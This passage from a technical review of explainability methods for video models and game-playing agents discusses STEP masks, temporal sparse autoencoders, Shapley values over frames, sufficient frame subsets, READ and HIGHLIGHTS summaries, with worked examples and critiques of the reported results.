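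A mask that kept everything would score well and explain nothing, so the method needs a limit on size. An obvious approach is to subtract a penalty for every pixel kept, but it is hard to balance that penalty against the probability. Li and colleagues instead adopted an idea from work on still images by Ruth Fong and colleagues, who fixed the area in advance. With a budget $v$ of 10 per cent, a clip of 16 frames measuring 112 by 112 pixels has about 20,000 sharp pixels. The search sorts the mask's values from highest to lowest and compares them with a template $r_v$, a list with ones in the first 10 per cent of places and zeros in the rest:

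$$L_S = \lVert \mathrm{sort}(M)-r_v\rVert^2$$

With ten pixels and a budget of two, a mask with values 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and seven zeros has a penalty of 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.14. The penalty is zero only when exactly two pixels are 1 and the rest are 0.

The budget covers the whole clip, so the search can distribute it unevenly across frames. Without a constraint on time, the masks jumped between frames, and with one of the classifiers they tended to fall at the beginning and end of the clip. Scattered fragments can also trigger the right answer without containing anything a person would recognise as evidence, much as tiny malicious changes to a photograph can fool a classifier. Penalising differences between neighbouring frames would prevent the jumps, but according to the paper, this tends to make the mask the same throughout, regardless of what each frame contains.

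STEP's solution is to slide a small ellipsoid through the mask, treating time as a third dimension. At each position, the software averages the mask values inside the ellipsoid. It then applies the same sorting penalty to these averages, which pushes the highest ones towards 1:

$$L_K=\lVert \mathrm{sort}(M*K)-r_{v'}\rVert^2$$

$K$ is the ellipsoid, $M*K$ is the list of averages, and $v'$ is the budget adjusted for the number of averages. In the 2020 version, the ellipsoid is 11 pixels wide, 11 pixels high and seven frames long. A region that is sharp in only one frame can fill at most about a quarter of the ellipsoid, while a region that continues through the neighbouring frames can fill it completely. Ellipsoids can overlap at slightly different positions, so the sharp region can bend to follow a moving object.

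The full search minimises

$$\lambda_1 L_S+\lambda_2 L_K-\Phi_c(M\otimes X)$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties. The 2021 version makes masks with budgets of 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent and adds them together, so regions that survive the smallest budget end up brightest.

#### How well it worked

The 2020 study used UCF101-24, a collection of short clips of actions such as skateboarding, and EPIC-Kitchens, which people filmed with head-mounted cameras while cooking. The team tested one network that processes blocks of frames together and another that processes each frame separately, then combines the results using a memory.

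The main test was a pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies in or very near a hand-drawn box around the relevant person or object. To test timing, the researchers attached background footage to each clip and checked whether the most important frame fell within the action. The table gives the percentage of hits for STEP, for the same search without smoothing in time, and for a simpler version that blurred the mask over neighbouring frames during the search.

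| Smoothing in time | Place, frames together | Place, frames separately | Timing, frames together | Timing, frames separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 47.2 | 34 | 31 |
| Simple blur, best width | 50.3 | 54.3 | 46 | 47 |
| STEP | 56.7 | 52.7 | 47 | 49 |

Smoothing helped in every column, but the ellipsoids clearly beat the simple blur in only one and did slightly worse in another. The timing test had about a hundred clips, so STEP's lead there is one or two clips. A version of Excitation Backprop, an older method designed for networks with memory, scored 57 on timing with the second network, well above both. The pointing game also rewards agreement with people, and a classifier may rely on something people would not choose.

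In 2021, Li and colleagues added insertion tests and Something-Something-V2, a collection of clips in which the label depends on how a hand moves an object. For the network that processes frames together, STEP's insertion score on the action clips was 0.761 without the smoothness term, 0.805 with an ellipsoid eight frames long, and 0.784 with one 14 frames long. On the kitchen clips, the corresponding scores were 0.448, 0.520 and 0.495. Longer ellipsoids can apparently remove too much. The smoothness term made little difference for the network that processes frames separately.

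STEP did best on the action clips, but on the hand movements it scored 0.39, compared with 0.54 for Grad-CAM. Insertion tests tend to favour smooth maps, so these scores don't establish that smoothness itself reflects how the model made its decisions. A stricter test on the action clips retrained the classifier on only the pixels that each method ranked highest. When 5 or 10 per cent of the pixels were kept, the classifiers retrained on STEP's choices were the most accurate. This is better evidence that the regions STEP chose contained useful information, but it concerns the retrained classifiers, not the one STEP had explained.

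The ellipsoid is based on the assumption that evidence lasts across frames. The classifiers received 16 frames spread over the whole clip, so eight frames cover half of it, or two seconds of a four-second clip. If a decision depends on one brief moment, the penalty favours spreading the highlighting to the surrounding frames.

STEP also makes the frames within one explanation agree, which is different from making an agent's successive explanations agree. If it were run separately on each decision, each search would be independent of the previous one.

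#### What followed

STEP is now mainly a method for newer work to improve on. *Disentangling Where and When* keeps the ellipsoid but shortens it to three frames, and searches for two masks instead of one: a pixel mask that marks important pixels, and a frame mask that marks important moments with one number per frame. When the frame mask discards a frame, the software replaces it with a copy of the nearest kept frame, which freezes the movement without blurring the objects. The ellipsoid applies only to the pixel mask, so the frame mask can pick out an isolated moment.

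The paper also turns the area budget into an upper limit. STEP's sorting penalty applies when a mask keeps too little as well as too much, so the mask fills the budget even when a smaller one would do. When only the excess was penalised, the pixel masks on two sets of kitchen videos covered about a fifth of the permitted area. The new method had the best deletion scores on most tests, while STEP and the other baselines benefited from their larger masks on insertion. Deletion was the less reliable test in the 2021 study, so the smaller masks are a clearer improvement than the scores.

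*READ* obtains the maps for all frames without a search, by breaking down the model's own calculation once. The maps therefore share a common basis and can still change with the action.

### Training the explainer on sequences

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates another network's internal numbers into a longer list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) uses DINOv2, a network trained on still images, in its main experiments. DINOv2 divides each frame into 256 patches and describes each with 768 numbers. A single number usually has no clear meaning because it contributes to many patterns.

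The autoencoder has 6,144 features and can use only 64 of them for each patch. For a patch's numbers $\mathbf{x}$, it calculates

$$\mathbf{z}=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{pre}})+\mathbf{b}_e),\,k\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_d\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The encoder weights $W_e$ produce a score for every feature. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores, here 64, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder weights $W_d$ then approximate the original numbers from the scores that remain. The $\mathbf{b}$ terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the rebuilt version $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as close to $\mathbf{x}$ as possible.

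Because each patch can use so few features, a feature tends to specialise in something recognisable. One responded to flat surfaces, and another to a hand pushing something off a table. A display of which features are active, and where, would tell a viewer more than a bright patch does. This would describe what the network has represented, but to explain a decision, researchers must also show that the decision depends on those features.

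#### Why features blink

The autoencoder chooses its top $k$ features for each frame separately, so a tiny change in the scores can change which features it keeps. In a simplified example with $k = 2$, the scores for hand, table and cup are 0.80, 0.61 and 0.60, so the autoencoder keeps hand and table. In the next frame the last two scores swap, and it keeps hand and cup. The table feature drops from 0.61 to zero, although its score changed by only 0.01. If the scores swap back, the table feature reappears.

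Dokme and Vishwanath correlated each feature's activity in one frame with its activity in the next. The average correlation was 0.435 for DINOv2's original numbers and 0.277 after a standard autoencoder, a drop of 36 per cent. They also tried autoencoders with selection rules that had no hard cutoff, but these rebuilt the original numbers very poorly.

Averaging the finished features made them less useful. The team judged how much useful information the features contained by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the action in a clip from the features alone. With 174 possible actions, random guessing would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. The probe was right 19.1 per cent of the time with the standard features, but only 7.1 per cent with an exponential average at $a = 0.3$.

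The averaging barely improved stability either. The correlation rose from 0.277 to 0.280, and with $a = 0.5$ it fell to 0.210. The researchers nevertheless claim that such averaging improves coherence "by construction". An exponential average should make successive values more alike, so these figures are odd enough to cast doubt on the comparison. The researchers also don't say in the main text whether they retrained the probe on the averaged features. If they didn't, accuracy may have fallen partly because the probe wasn't trained on such inputs.

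#### Rewarding features that persist

The alternative is to train the autoencoder to select features consistently. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues developed this approach for language models in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Standard features in these models often respond to single words and flicker as the text proceeds. The researchers reasoned that a passage's topic usually lasts for many words while its grammar changes from word to word, so they trained a fifth of the features to stay similar between neighbouring words and left the rest free to change. When they joined a passage by Newton, a genetics question and part of the Bhagavad Gita, the steady features changed at the boundaries between the texts.

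Dokme and Vishwanath adapted the reward to video by comparing the features at the same position in successive frames:

$$L_{\mathrm{temp}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{z}_{t,i},\mathbf{z}_{t+1,i})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{z}_{t,i},\mathbf{z}_{t+1,j})/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_{t,i}$ is the feature list for patch $i$ in frame $t$, and $N$ is the number of patches compared. The similarity, sim, is 1 when two lists have the same proportions, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the formula separates similar lists from less similar ones. The loss is small when a patch resembles itself in the next frame more than it resembles other patches.

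The comparison with other patches prevents the uninformative solution that earned high stability scores. Suppose there are two patches and $\tau$ is 0.1. If a patch has a similarity of 0.9 with itself in the next frame and 0.2 with the other patch, its loss is about 0.001. If every patch always has identical features, both similarities are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, so training discourages constant features.

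Another version, marked "+M" for Matryoshka (nested Russian dolls), requires a fifth of the features to rebuild the patch reasonably well on their own, and the rest add detail. In the table, reconstruction is the share of the variation in DINOv2's numbers that the autoencoder recovers.

| Features | Reconstruction | Correlation with next frame | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2's own numbers | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
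| Standard autoencoder | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Exponential average, $a = 0.3$ | – | 0.280 | 7.1% |
| Temporal | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Temporal+M, balanced | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| Temporal+M, most stable | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

Temporal training made the features steadier without making them less useful to the probe, but it made reconstruction worse. The steadiest version recovers 28 per cent of the variation in the original numbers, compared with 45 per cent for the standard one. Whatever the steadiest version loses can't appear in an explanation, even if the model used it. Its correlation is also higher than that of DINOv2's own numbers, which the paper presents as a success, but this could equally mean that the training removed some real changes.

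Another test removed the ten features on which the probe relied most. With the basic temporal version, accuracy fell from 20.2 to 10.9 per cent, while removing ten random features made no difference. With the standard autoencoder, removing the top ten lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. A display would be easier to follow if most of the evidence were in a few features. However, the experiment covers only the probe and doesn't test whether another system using DINOv2 would depend on the same features.

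The training assumes that each screen position shows similar content from frame to frame. If a hand moves out of a patch, the loss still favours keeping the hand's features there, much like the trail that averaging leaves. The assumption suits Something-Something-V2, where the camera is usually still. Kinetics-400 clips have more camera movement, and probe accuracy on them was 33.3 per cent with DINOv2's own numbers, 28.3 per cent with the standard autoencoder and 30.5 per cent with the temporal one. Following objects with optical flow might help, but the team chose not to depend on extra software.

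### When to smooth

Smoothing should remove only variation that the earlier checks have shown to be noise. Much of this noise can be removed without mixing in evidence from earlier decisions. Averaging five runs of a sampling method on the same frame leaves 20 per cent of the sampling variance, slightly more than the exponential average leaves with $a = 0.3$. It takes five times as much computing as a single run, so it suits recordings better than live displays.

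SmoothGrad does something similar for gradient methods by averaging the maps from many copies of the input, each with different faint noise added. In the 2021 comparison by Li and colleagues, averaging over 50 copies raised the gradient method's insertion score on the action clips from 0.61 to 0.73 with the network that processes frames together.

If too much noise remains, an exponential average can follow, provided that it starts again at genuine changes:

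$$s(t)=\begin{cases}E(t) & \text{at a reset}\\ a\,E(t)+(1-a)\,s(t-1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Sengupta and colleagues make the same exception in their account of stability. For an agent, the average should reset after a cut to a new scene, a switch to an action with a different effect, or a change in the actions' advantages too large to come from faint noise. When Ms. Pac-Man eats a power pill, the old average should be discarded at once. In the earlier switch from A to B, a reset would give B its full share at the first decision instead of 0.30.

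These triggers don't fire when an agent takes the same action for a new reason, but repeated runs can catch some of those cases. If five maps of the new frame are similar to each other but differ from the displayed average, the average should be reset. A jump in a map that was computed only once should not trigger a reset, because flicker would then cause resets too. Extra runs are most useful for the first map after a reset, which has no earlier maps to average with.

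Anyone testing such a display should score the first decisions after each change separately, since they are usually too few to affect the average much.

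## Explaining a stretch of video instead of a single frame

Even with smoothing, the viewer gets an explanation for every decision, or 450 in a minute of Ms. Pac-Man. An explanation can instead cover an interval, such as the two seconds in which a ghost chases the player, or an event, such as eating a power pill. With two-second intervals, the same minute needs only 30 explanations, and the viewer has two seconds for each instead of 0.13. Intervals also help when a classifier makes only one decision about a whole clip, because "the ball went in between seconds 3 and 4" is easier to use than a separate score for every frame.

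### How near-identical frames share credit

Neighbouring frames often contain the same evidence, so a method that scores them separately has to divide the credit among them. SHAP credits each frame with its Shapley value, which is how much adding the frame raises the model's score, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose $n$ near-identical frames show a ball in a net. Whichever of them is added first raises the score for "goal" by 0.6, and the others add nothing. Each frame comes first in $1/n$ of the orders, so its average contribution is $0.6/n$, which is 0.3 for two frames and 0.06 for ten.

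A goal that lasts a third of a second fills two frames at 6 frames a second and ten at 30. If a single frame of the scoreboard adds 0.1 regardless of the order in which frames are added, it ranks below the goal frames at 6 frames a second and above all of them at 30. The higher frame rate makes the decisive event look unimportant, although neither the event nor the model has changed.

Hiding one frame at a time would be even more misleading. If ten frames are nearly identical, hiding any one leaves nine others like it, so the score never drops and every frame appears unimportant.

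Adding up the Shapley values over the event restores the full 0.6 at any frame rate. But the sum can still be larger for a longer event, even when a shorter one would raise the score just as much. Suppose the goal fills two frames and a later replay fills one, and any of the three is enough to raise the score by 0.6. Each frame receives 0.2, so the goal gets 0.4 and the replay gets 0.2. If the method treats the goal and the replay as one input each, both receive 0.3.

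Treating intervals as inputs also reduces computation. A clip divided into 12 intervals has 4,096 possible combinations, few enough to test them all. Treating 180 frames as separate inputs gives too many combinations to test, so they have to be sampled.

### Frames beside words

In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) computed Shapley values for six video-language models answering multiple-choice questions, treating each frame and each word as one input. The values measured each input's effect on the model's raw score for the letter of the correct answer. They removed a frame by setting all its pixels to zero and a word by replacing it with a blank space. They estimated the values from 5,000 sampled combinations of inputs, using 50 or 60 questions from each of four video collections.

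Two measures summarise the results. Video's total share is the sum of the frames' absolute Shapley values divided by the sum for all inputs. The average frame's share compares the mean absolute Shapley value of a frame with the means for a question word and an answer word. On both measures, a share of one third would mean that video, question and answers were balanced.

The table shows the results of the four newer models on EgoSchema, a set of multiple-choice questions about first-person videos. Each question has five possible answers, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

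| Model | Frames | Video's total share | Average frame's share | Accuracy | Accuracy without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 56% | 38% |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 72% | 46% |
| LongVA | 128 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 48% | 38% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 70% | 44% |

The answer options accounted for more than half of the total for all four models. Pollard and Wray conclude that the models underuse video and consistently give individual frames too little weight compared with text.

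The second part of that conclusion is hard to separate from the effect of the number of frames. Suppose ten near-identical frames have a value of 0.06 each, while the average question word has 0.1 and the average answer word 0.2. The average frame's share is 0.06/0.36, or 17 per cent. With only two of those frames, at 0.3 each, the share would be 0.3/0.6, or 50 per cent, for the same event. The models differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the pattern in the table comes from the number of frames.

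Video's total share is better evidence that text dominated, but it sums absolute values, so sampling errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. Using 180 frames adds more of these errors than using 16, so VideoLLaMA3's 0.30 may be too high.

Hiding all the frames at once avoids both difficulties. VideoLLaMA3's accuracy then fell by 26 percentage points, so the video as a whole mattered a lot even though most single frames seemed to matter little. Hiding the question lowered its accuracy by only 6 points, and LLaVA-Video answered two more questions correctly without it. Apparently, these models could often pick the option that best matched the video without the question. An explanation of such an answer shows why the option fitted the clip, which may have little to do with what the user asked.

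In one EgoSchema example, frames with extremely similar content received very different Shapley values. Inputs that contribute equally should get equal values, so either the sampling was too coarse or the model responded differently to frames that a person could hardly tell apart. In either case, the differences don't give a viewer a usable reason for the decision. But the values often had the same sign over several consecutive frames, which is some support for explaining intervals instead of single frames.

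### Choosing where an interval begins and ends

Fixed-length windows are simple, but they can split an event or join unrelated ones. Better boundaries are the changes that should reset a running average, such as a cut or a switch to an action with a different effect, and the moments when an object enters or leaves. In a game, the program can supply these boundaries, such as the start and end of a power pill's effect. As with resets, a single jump in the highlighting is not enough to mark a boundary.

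To test a proposed boundary, an analyst can hide the stretch of video before it, then the stretch after it, then both, and record how far the score falls each time. The table shows three invented cases in which hiding both stretches lowers the score by 0.6.

| Relation between the stretches | First hidden | Second hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contain the same evidence | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
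| They contain separate evidence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The model needs both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When the two separate drops add up to the joint drop, each stretch can have its own explanation. Otherwise, the explanation should present both stretches together. A cup on a table and the same cup on the floor may each have little effect on a model's decision, but together they show that the cup fell.

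An explanation may need to combine stretches of video that aren't next to each other. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Adaptation*, describe a video-language model that had to explain a death the video doesn't show. The frames most important to the original model's answer came from a phone call, and it wrongly blamed delayed help. The team then mixed in settings from the language model it was built on, to restore some of its ability to reason about time. The altered model answered correctly, and its important frames showed two separate events, the victim being restrained and later lying motionless.

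One interval covering both events would include everything between them, so a list of two short clips would be a better explanation. The example is only an illustration, since Fu and colleagues did not hide the two events to check that the answer depended on them. They also scaled each model's frame scores separately, so the scores can rank frames within a model but cannot show which model relied more on an event.

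### Finding the fewest frames that keep the answer

Instead of dividing credit among all the frames, a method can look for a few frames that are enough by themselves. Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, adapts this idea from work by Brandon Carter and colleagues on other kinds of data. A set of frames $S$ is sufficient for answer $c$ if

$$\frac{\Phi_c(V)-\Phi_c(V_S)}{\Phi_c(V)}\le\tau$$

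$\Phi_c(V)$ is the probability the model gives the answer on the full video, and $\Phi_c(V_S)$ is the probability it gives when only the frames in $S$ remain. The threshold $\tau$ is the largest acceptable relative drop in this probability. Most of the experiments used 0.1, so if the probability was 90 per cent on the full video, it had to be at least 81 per cent on the frames in $S$.

Most video classifiers need a fixed number of frames, so the method fills each gap with a copy of the nearest earlier kept frame, or the nearest later one if there is no earlier one. The altered clip looks like a slide show of real frames. In the paper's tests, filling gaps this way changed the models' outputs less than using black frames or average colours did.

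The search tries removing each frame in turn, drops the one whose removal leaves the model most confident, and repeats until it has ranked every frame. It then restores frames, starting with the last one dropped, until the set is sufficient. Ranking 16 frames takes 16 + 15 + … + 2 = 135 runs of the model. The search finds a small set, but not necessarily the smallest, because it never reconsiders a frame it has dropped.

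#### Why there can be several answers

Any one of the ten near-identical goal frames might be sufficient. The search would return one of them, depending on slight differences in the model's confidence. A viewer who saw only that frame could wrongly conclude that the other nine didn't matter.

To find alternatives, the method hides the frames it has chosen and searches the rest until the remaining frames no longer support the answer. The ten goal frames could produce ten explanations with the same content. Wijayasingha acknowledges that the method can't detect such repetition. A display would have to group similar sets to avoid repeating the same reason.

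A sufficient frame is also different from a necessary one. Each goal frame is sufficient on its own, so none is necessary while another remains. With the fallen cup, both moments are necessary, so neither is sufficient alone.

#### Results

On UCF101, a collection of action clips, a network called MC3-18 needed an average of 1.1 frames out of 16. Its accuracy was 84 per cent on the chosen frames and 85 per cent on the full clips, so it could recognise most actions from about one frame. On the hand movements in Something-Something-V2, a network called V-JEPA 2 needed an average of 3.4 frames out of 16. That average may be wrong, because the published averages for V-JEPA 2 match those for a second network on UCF101 at all six thresholds, which looks like a copying error.

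The search ranked frames better than seven alternatives in an insertion test. For V-JEPA 2 it scored 0.783, compared with 0.573 for Shapley values and 0.572 for a random order. Part of that lead comes from the choice of test, because the search ranks frames by the same probability that the test measures, and presumably the test fills gaps in the same way. Shapley values did about as well as a random order with all four networks, perhaps because near-identical frames receive such similar credit that sampling errors determine their ranking.

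The sets also helped explain mistakes. In one clip, a person pretends to put an object into a backpack, then takes it out again. V-JEPA 2 labelled this "stuffing something into something", and the frames sufficient for that label came mainly from the early part of the clip. A set chosen to support the correct label, "pretending to put something into something", included the moment when the object came back out. With only that set as input, the model's probability for the correct label rose from 0.09 to 0.91. The clip therefore contained evidence for the correct label that the network could use, but other frames had outweighed it.

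Wijayasingha also suggests that networks with more sufficient sets per clip are more accurate. V-JEPA 2 averaged 3.6 sets and was right 67 per cent of the time, while TimeSformer averaged 1.9 and was right 48 per cent. But TimeSformer received only eight frames per clip, which limited how many separate sets it could have.

### Masks trained on whole episodes

An agent's decisions form a sequence, so one way to explain them is to look for evidence that supports the whole sequence. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt at this in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted the economist Clive Granger's definition of causality for time series, in which a cause is something that helps to predict its effect.

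Under one definition, features cause a sequence of actions if the agent chooses better actions with those features than without them, while all other features stay available. Each feature is a series of values over several frames, such as a car's recent positions. The definition therefore treats the car's movement as one piece of evidence instead of dividing credit among its near-identical appearances.

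"Better" means closer to the best possible action, which nobody knows for most game states. The team solved this with the triangle inequality, the rule that one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together. If hiding some features leaves the agent's action unchanged, it can't have moved the agent further from the best action. The method therefore only needs to compare the agent with itself. It trains a second network to produce a mask $g(s_t)$, with values between 0 and 1 for the pixels in the agent's state $s_t$. Writing $\tilde{s}_t$ for the masked state, the training minimises

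$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\Big(\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(\tilde{s}_t),\pi(s_t)\big)+\alpha\,\lVert v(\tilde{s}_t)-v(s_t)\rVert\Big)-\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T}\lVert 1-g(s_t)\rVert_1$$

The first term measures how much masking changes the agent's action probabilities $\pi$, and the second measures how much it changes the estimate of future reward $v$. The last term rewards dark masks, so the network learns to keep as little of the picture as possible. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the terms, and $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. The agent stays fixed. Training used 10,000 recorded episodes of 64 steps, after which the network could make a mask quickly.

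For an agent without memory, this sum splits into a separate term for each decision, so training on episodes mainly changes how heavily each decision counts. The agents in the main experiments had memory, so hiding something early in an episode could also affect later decisions.

The trained mask works on pixels in individual frames, so near-identical evidence is a problem again. If two frames show the same car, the reward for darker masks favours keeping the car visible in one frame and hiding it in the other. Shi and colleagues warn that frames that look faint in their masks may still be important.

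#### Tests on Atari games

The team looked at marked examples from Ms. Pac-Man and judged its masks more precise than maps from SARFA, the blurring method and a gradient method. In a stronger test, the team trained new agents that each saw only the pixels one method had selected. In the driving game Enduro, the average score was 2,903 with the new masks, 2,369 with SARFA, 1,741 with the blurring method and 819 with the gradient method. As with STEP's retraining test, this doesn't show that the original agent used the selected pixels.

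The team also hid parts of the picture in some of an agent's four stacked frames while it played. Hiding them in any one of the three earlier frames made little difference. Hiding them in only the newest frame hurt performance more, and hiding them in the three most recent frames made performance nearly collapse. Testing each earlier frame separately would have made all three seem unimportant, although the agent needed some of them to detect movement.

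### A peak moment and a test of whether it mattered

*When, Where, and Why* (Kataria, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains a video-language model that describes faces. For a label such as "happy" or "black hair", the method finds a peak moment, makes a map of that frame, and then tests whether the model needed the evidence.

To find the peak, the method calculates a gradient-based score for every frame. It averages the scores over windows of 1, 4 and 8 frames, rescales each set of averages and multiplies the three results together:

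$$C_f=\hat{s}^{(1)}_f\,\hat{s}^{(4)}_f\,\hat{s}^{(8)}_f$$

The frame with the highest product is the peak. Suppose one frame scores 0.9 with the shortest window but only 0.2 and 0.3 with the longer ones, while another scores 0.5 with all three. Their products are 0.054 and 0.125, so the second frame is the peak. Multiplying the scores filters out isolated noise, but it would also miss a genuine expression that lasted only one frame.

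The map combines attention weights, which determine how much each part of the picture draws on the others inside the network. The method discards the lowest 70 per cent of weights in each layer and multiplies the layers together. Neither the part of the network that processes the picture nor the map's formula uses the label, so a given frame produces the same map for "black hair" as for "happy". The map can show which parts of the face had the most weight in the network, but not why the network chose one label over another.

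The necessity check blurs the peak frame and queries the model again about whether the label applies. It then divides how often the answer changes by how often it changes when a random frame is blurred instead. A ratio above 1 means that the peak frame mattered more than a random one, and the ratios for frames were between 1.28 and 1.76. For regions, the check compared blurring the brightest tenth of the map with blurring a random area of the same size, and the ratios were between 1.44 and 1.93.

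A ratio doesn't show how often the answer changed, since 1.5 could mean 60 per cent against 40 or 3 per cent against 2. The comparison for regions is also easy to beat, because random areas can fall on the background while the map tends to highlight the face. Blurring other parts of the face would be a fairer control.

Blurring one frame has the same limitation as hiding one of the ten goal frames. If a smile lasts for several near-identical frames, the model can still detect it in the others. A better test would blur every frame of the smile and compare the effect with that of blurring random intervals of the same length.

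Kataria and colleagues call their evidence causal only in the sense that removing it changes the prediction, and they don't claim to recover the model's full reasoning. Their "why" therefore shows that a moment mattered to the prediction, but not how the model used it.

### Reading contributions from a running summary

All these methods either change the input or use gradients. *READ* instead takes the contributions from the calculation that the model has already done. It works on VideoMamba, a state-space model, which goes through a video piece by piece and keeps a running summary. In simplified form, the summary after step $s$ is

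$$h_s=a_s h_{s-1}+b_s u_s$$

where $u_s$ is the new piece, $b_s$ sets how much of it enters the summary, and $a_s$ sets how much of the old summary survives. Both settings depend on the video, but after one run of the model they are known numbers. The final summary is then a sum with one term for each piece:

$$h_S=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(a_{s+1}a_{s+2}\cdots a_S\big)\,b_s u_s$$

If three frames each add 1 to a summary, and half of the summary carries over to the next step, the final summary is 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.75. The last frame accounts for 57 per cent of it and the first for 14 per cent.

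This also explains why other methods often rank VideoMamba's first frame highest. The model scans each video in both directions, and its classifier reads the end of the backward scan. That scan processes the first frame last, so the frame's contribution has decayed least. A method that adds up magnitudes will favour that frame whatever it contains.

*READ* reduces this bias by measuring whether each contribution pushes towards or away from the answer, so a large contribution that does neither gets little credit. On the clips where Layer-CAM often ranked the first frame highest, *READ*'s method ranked it highest 28 per cent of the time, and MambaLRP, the relevance propagation method, 67 per cent. Both figures are well above chance, so some bias remains. A test on clips of pure noise, which contain no events, gave similar results. On Something-Something-V2, *READ*'s method showed almost no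 preference for early frames, while MambaLRP showed a strong one.

#### Finding an annotated interval

The COIN collection of instructional videos includes human-marked start and end times for each step, so the researchers could check whether the highlighting fell within a marked interval. The table gives the range across three sizes of VideoMamba, each tested on 300 clips.

| Method | Top frame inside the step | Share of highlighting inside the step |
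|---|---|---|
| READ | 53–59% | 60–61% |
| MambaLRP | 47–50% | 55–57% |
| Layer-CAM | 18–37% | 34–45% |
| Random | 44–52% | 50% |

The steps filled about half of each clip on average, so chance is about 50 per cent in both columns. *READ* came first in both, but with 300 clips, its lowest top-frame result could easily be luck. The share of highlighting is steadier evidence, though 60 per cent is a modest improvement. A model may also recognise a task from something outside the marked step, such as the tools on the table, and a faithful explanation should then highlight that.

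The advantage also depended on the videos. On Something-Something-V2, the collection where movement matters most, MambaLRP scored 0.184 in the test that ranks whole frames, better than *READ*'s 0.154. Without its later clean-up steps, *READ* scored 0.174. Those steps concentrate the highlighting in fewer places, which makes a map easier to read but here made it a poorer guide to the important moments.

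#### What the sum leaves out

The division into pieces is exact within each layer of the network but approximate across layers. Another gap concerns gates, which are numbers that strengthen or weaken parts of each layer's output. The researchers ran one video through the network with the gates taken from another. In about 90 per cent of 40 pairs from each of two collections, the network predicted the label it had given the video that supplied the gates. When they took the settings of the running summary from the other video instead, this happened in at most 2 per cent of pairs.

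*READ* includes the gates in its scores as fixed multipliers. But the gates also depend on the video, and the method doesn't trace that dependence back to particular frames, so some of a frame's influence may be missing from its score.

The method is fast enough to use often because it needs only one run of the model and no gradients. A memory-saving version adds 172 milliseconds to the classification time. An interval's score is the sum of its frames' scores. Longer intervals will tend to have larger sums, so a fair comparison uses intervals of similar length or also reports the average score per second.

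### Several decisions in one explanation

For a classifier, an explanation of an interval combines evidence for a single decision. But two seconds of Ms. Pac-Man contain 15 decisions, which may have different reasons. If the agent relies on a ghost for the first eight and on a pellet for the last seven, a summary of the two seconds gives the ghost 53 per cent of the credit and the pellet 47 per cent. A viewer would probably think, wrongly, that the agent had weighed the two against each other.

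Ending each interval where the reasons change would avoid this, but it requires knowing when they changed. If the reasons change often, each interval covers little more than one decision. A display could mark where the action changed within an interval and let the viewer open the individual maps, so that the summary doesn't hide a brief but important reason.

An alternative is to explain one important decision, such as turning out of a corridor, with evidence from the seconds before it. This works only if the evidence could still affect the decision. For example, an agent that sees only four frames at a time and has no memory can't have reacted to a ghost that left the screen two seconds earlier.

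Research on learning suggests that fewer explanations, each shown for longer, should be easier to follow, but none of the papers on these methods reports in its main text whether intervals, frame sets or peak moments helped viewers understand a model. Kataria and colleagues ran two studies with ten participants who had experience in computer vision. In one, participants read a description and chose the matching video from four candidates, answering correctly in 95 per cent of 917 trials. But the descriptions were training material for the model, and the participants did not evaluate its explanations.

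## Choosing moments and holding them still

Explaining intervals reduces the number of explanations, but the viewer still gets one for every stretch of the video. A display can instead show a few important decisions and leave each on screen long enough to study. Its designers have to choose which decisions to show, then whether to show them as clips or stills. Some experiments have changed the format and the explanation at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

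A strategy summary is a short set of clips or stills that shows how an agent behaves. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, viewers gained more from the selection of clips than from the saliency maps. The selection was based on an algorithm from *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018).

### How HIGHLIGHTS selects clips

HIGHLIGHTS treats a state as important if a bad choice there would cost the agent a lot of future reward. It measures this as the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values:

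$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

In the original experiments, the agent played 50 games while the algorithm kept a running record of the latest 40 states and actions. At each decision, it did the following:

1. It calculated the importance of the current state.
2. If the summary had fewer than five clips, the state earned a place. If the summary was full, the state had to be more important than the least important one already there, whose clip it then replaced.
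3. Ten decisions later, it saved the latest 40 states as the clip. Each clip therefore showed 29 states before the important one and ten after it.
4. It considered no other state until 50 decisions after the chosen one, so clips from the same game could not overlap.

The limit of five clips, called the budget, keeps the viewing time short. The states before and after give context, since a single frame of Pac-Man turning left shows little about what he was avoiding.

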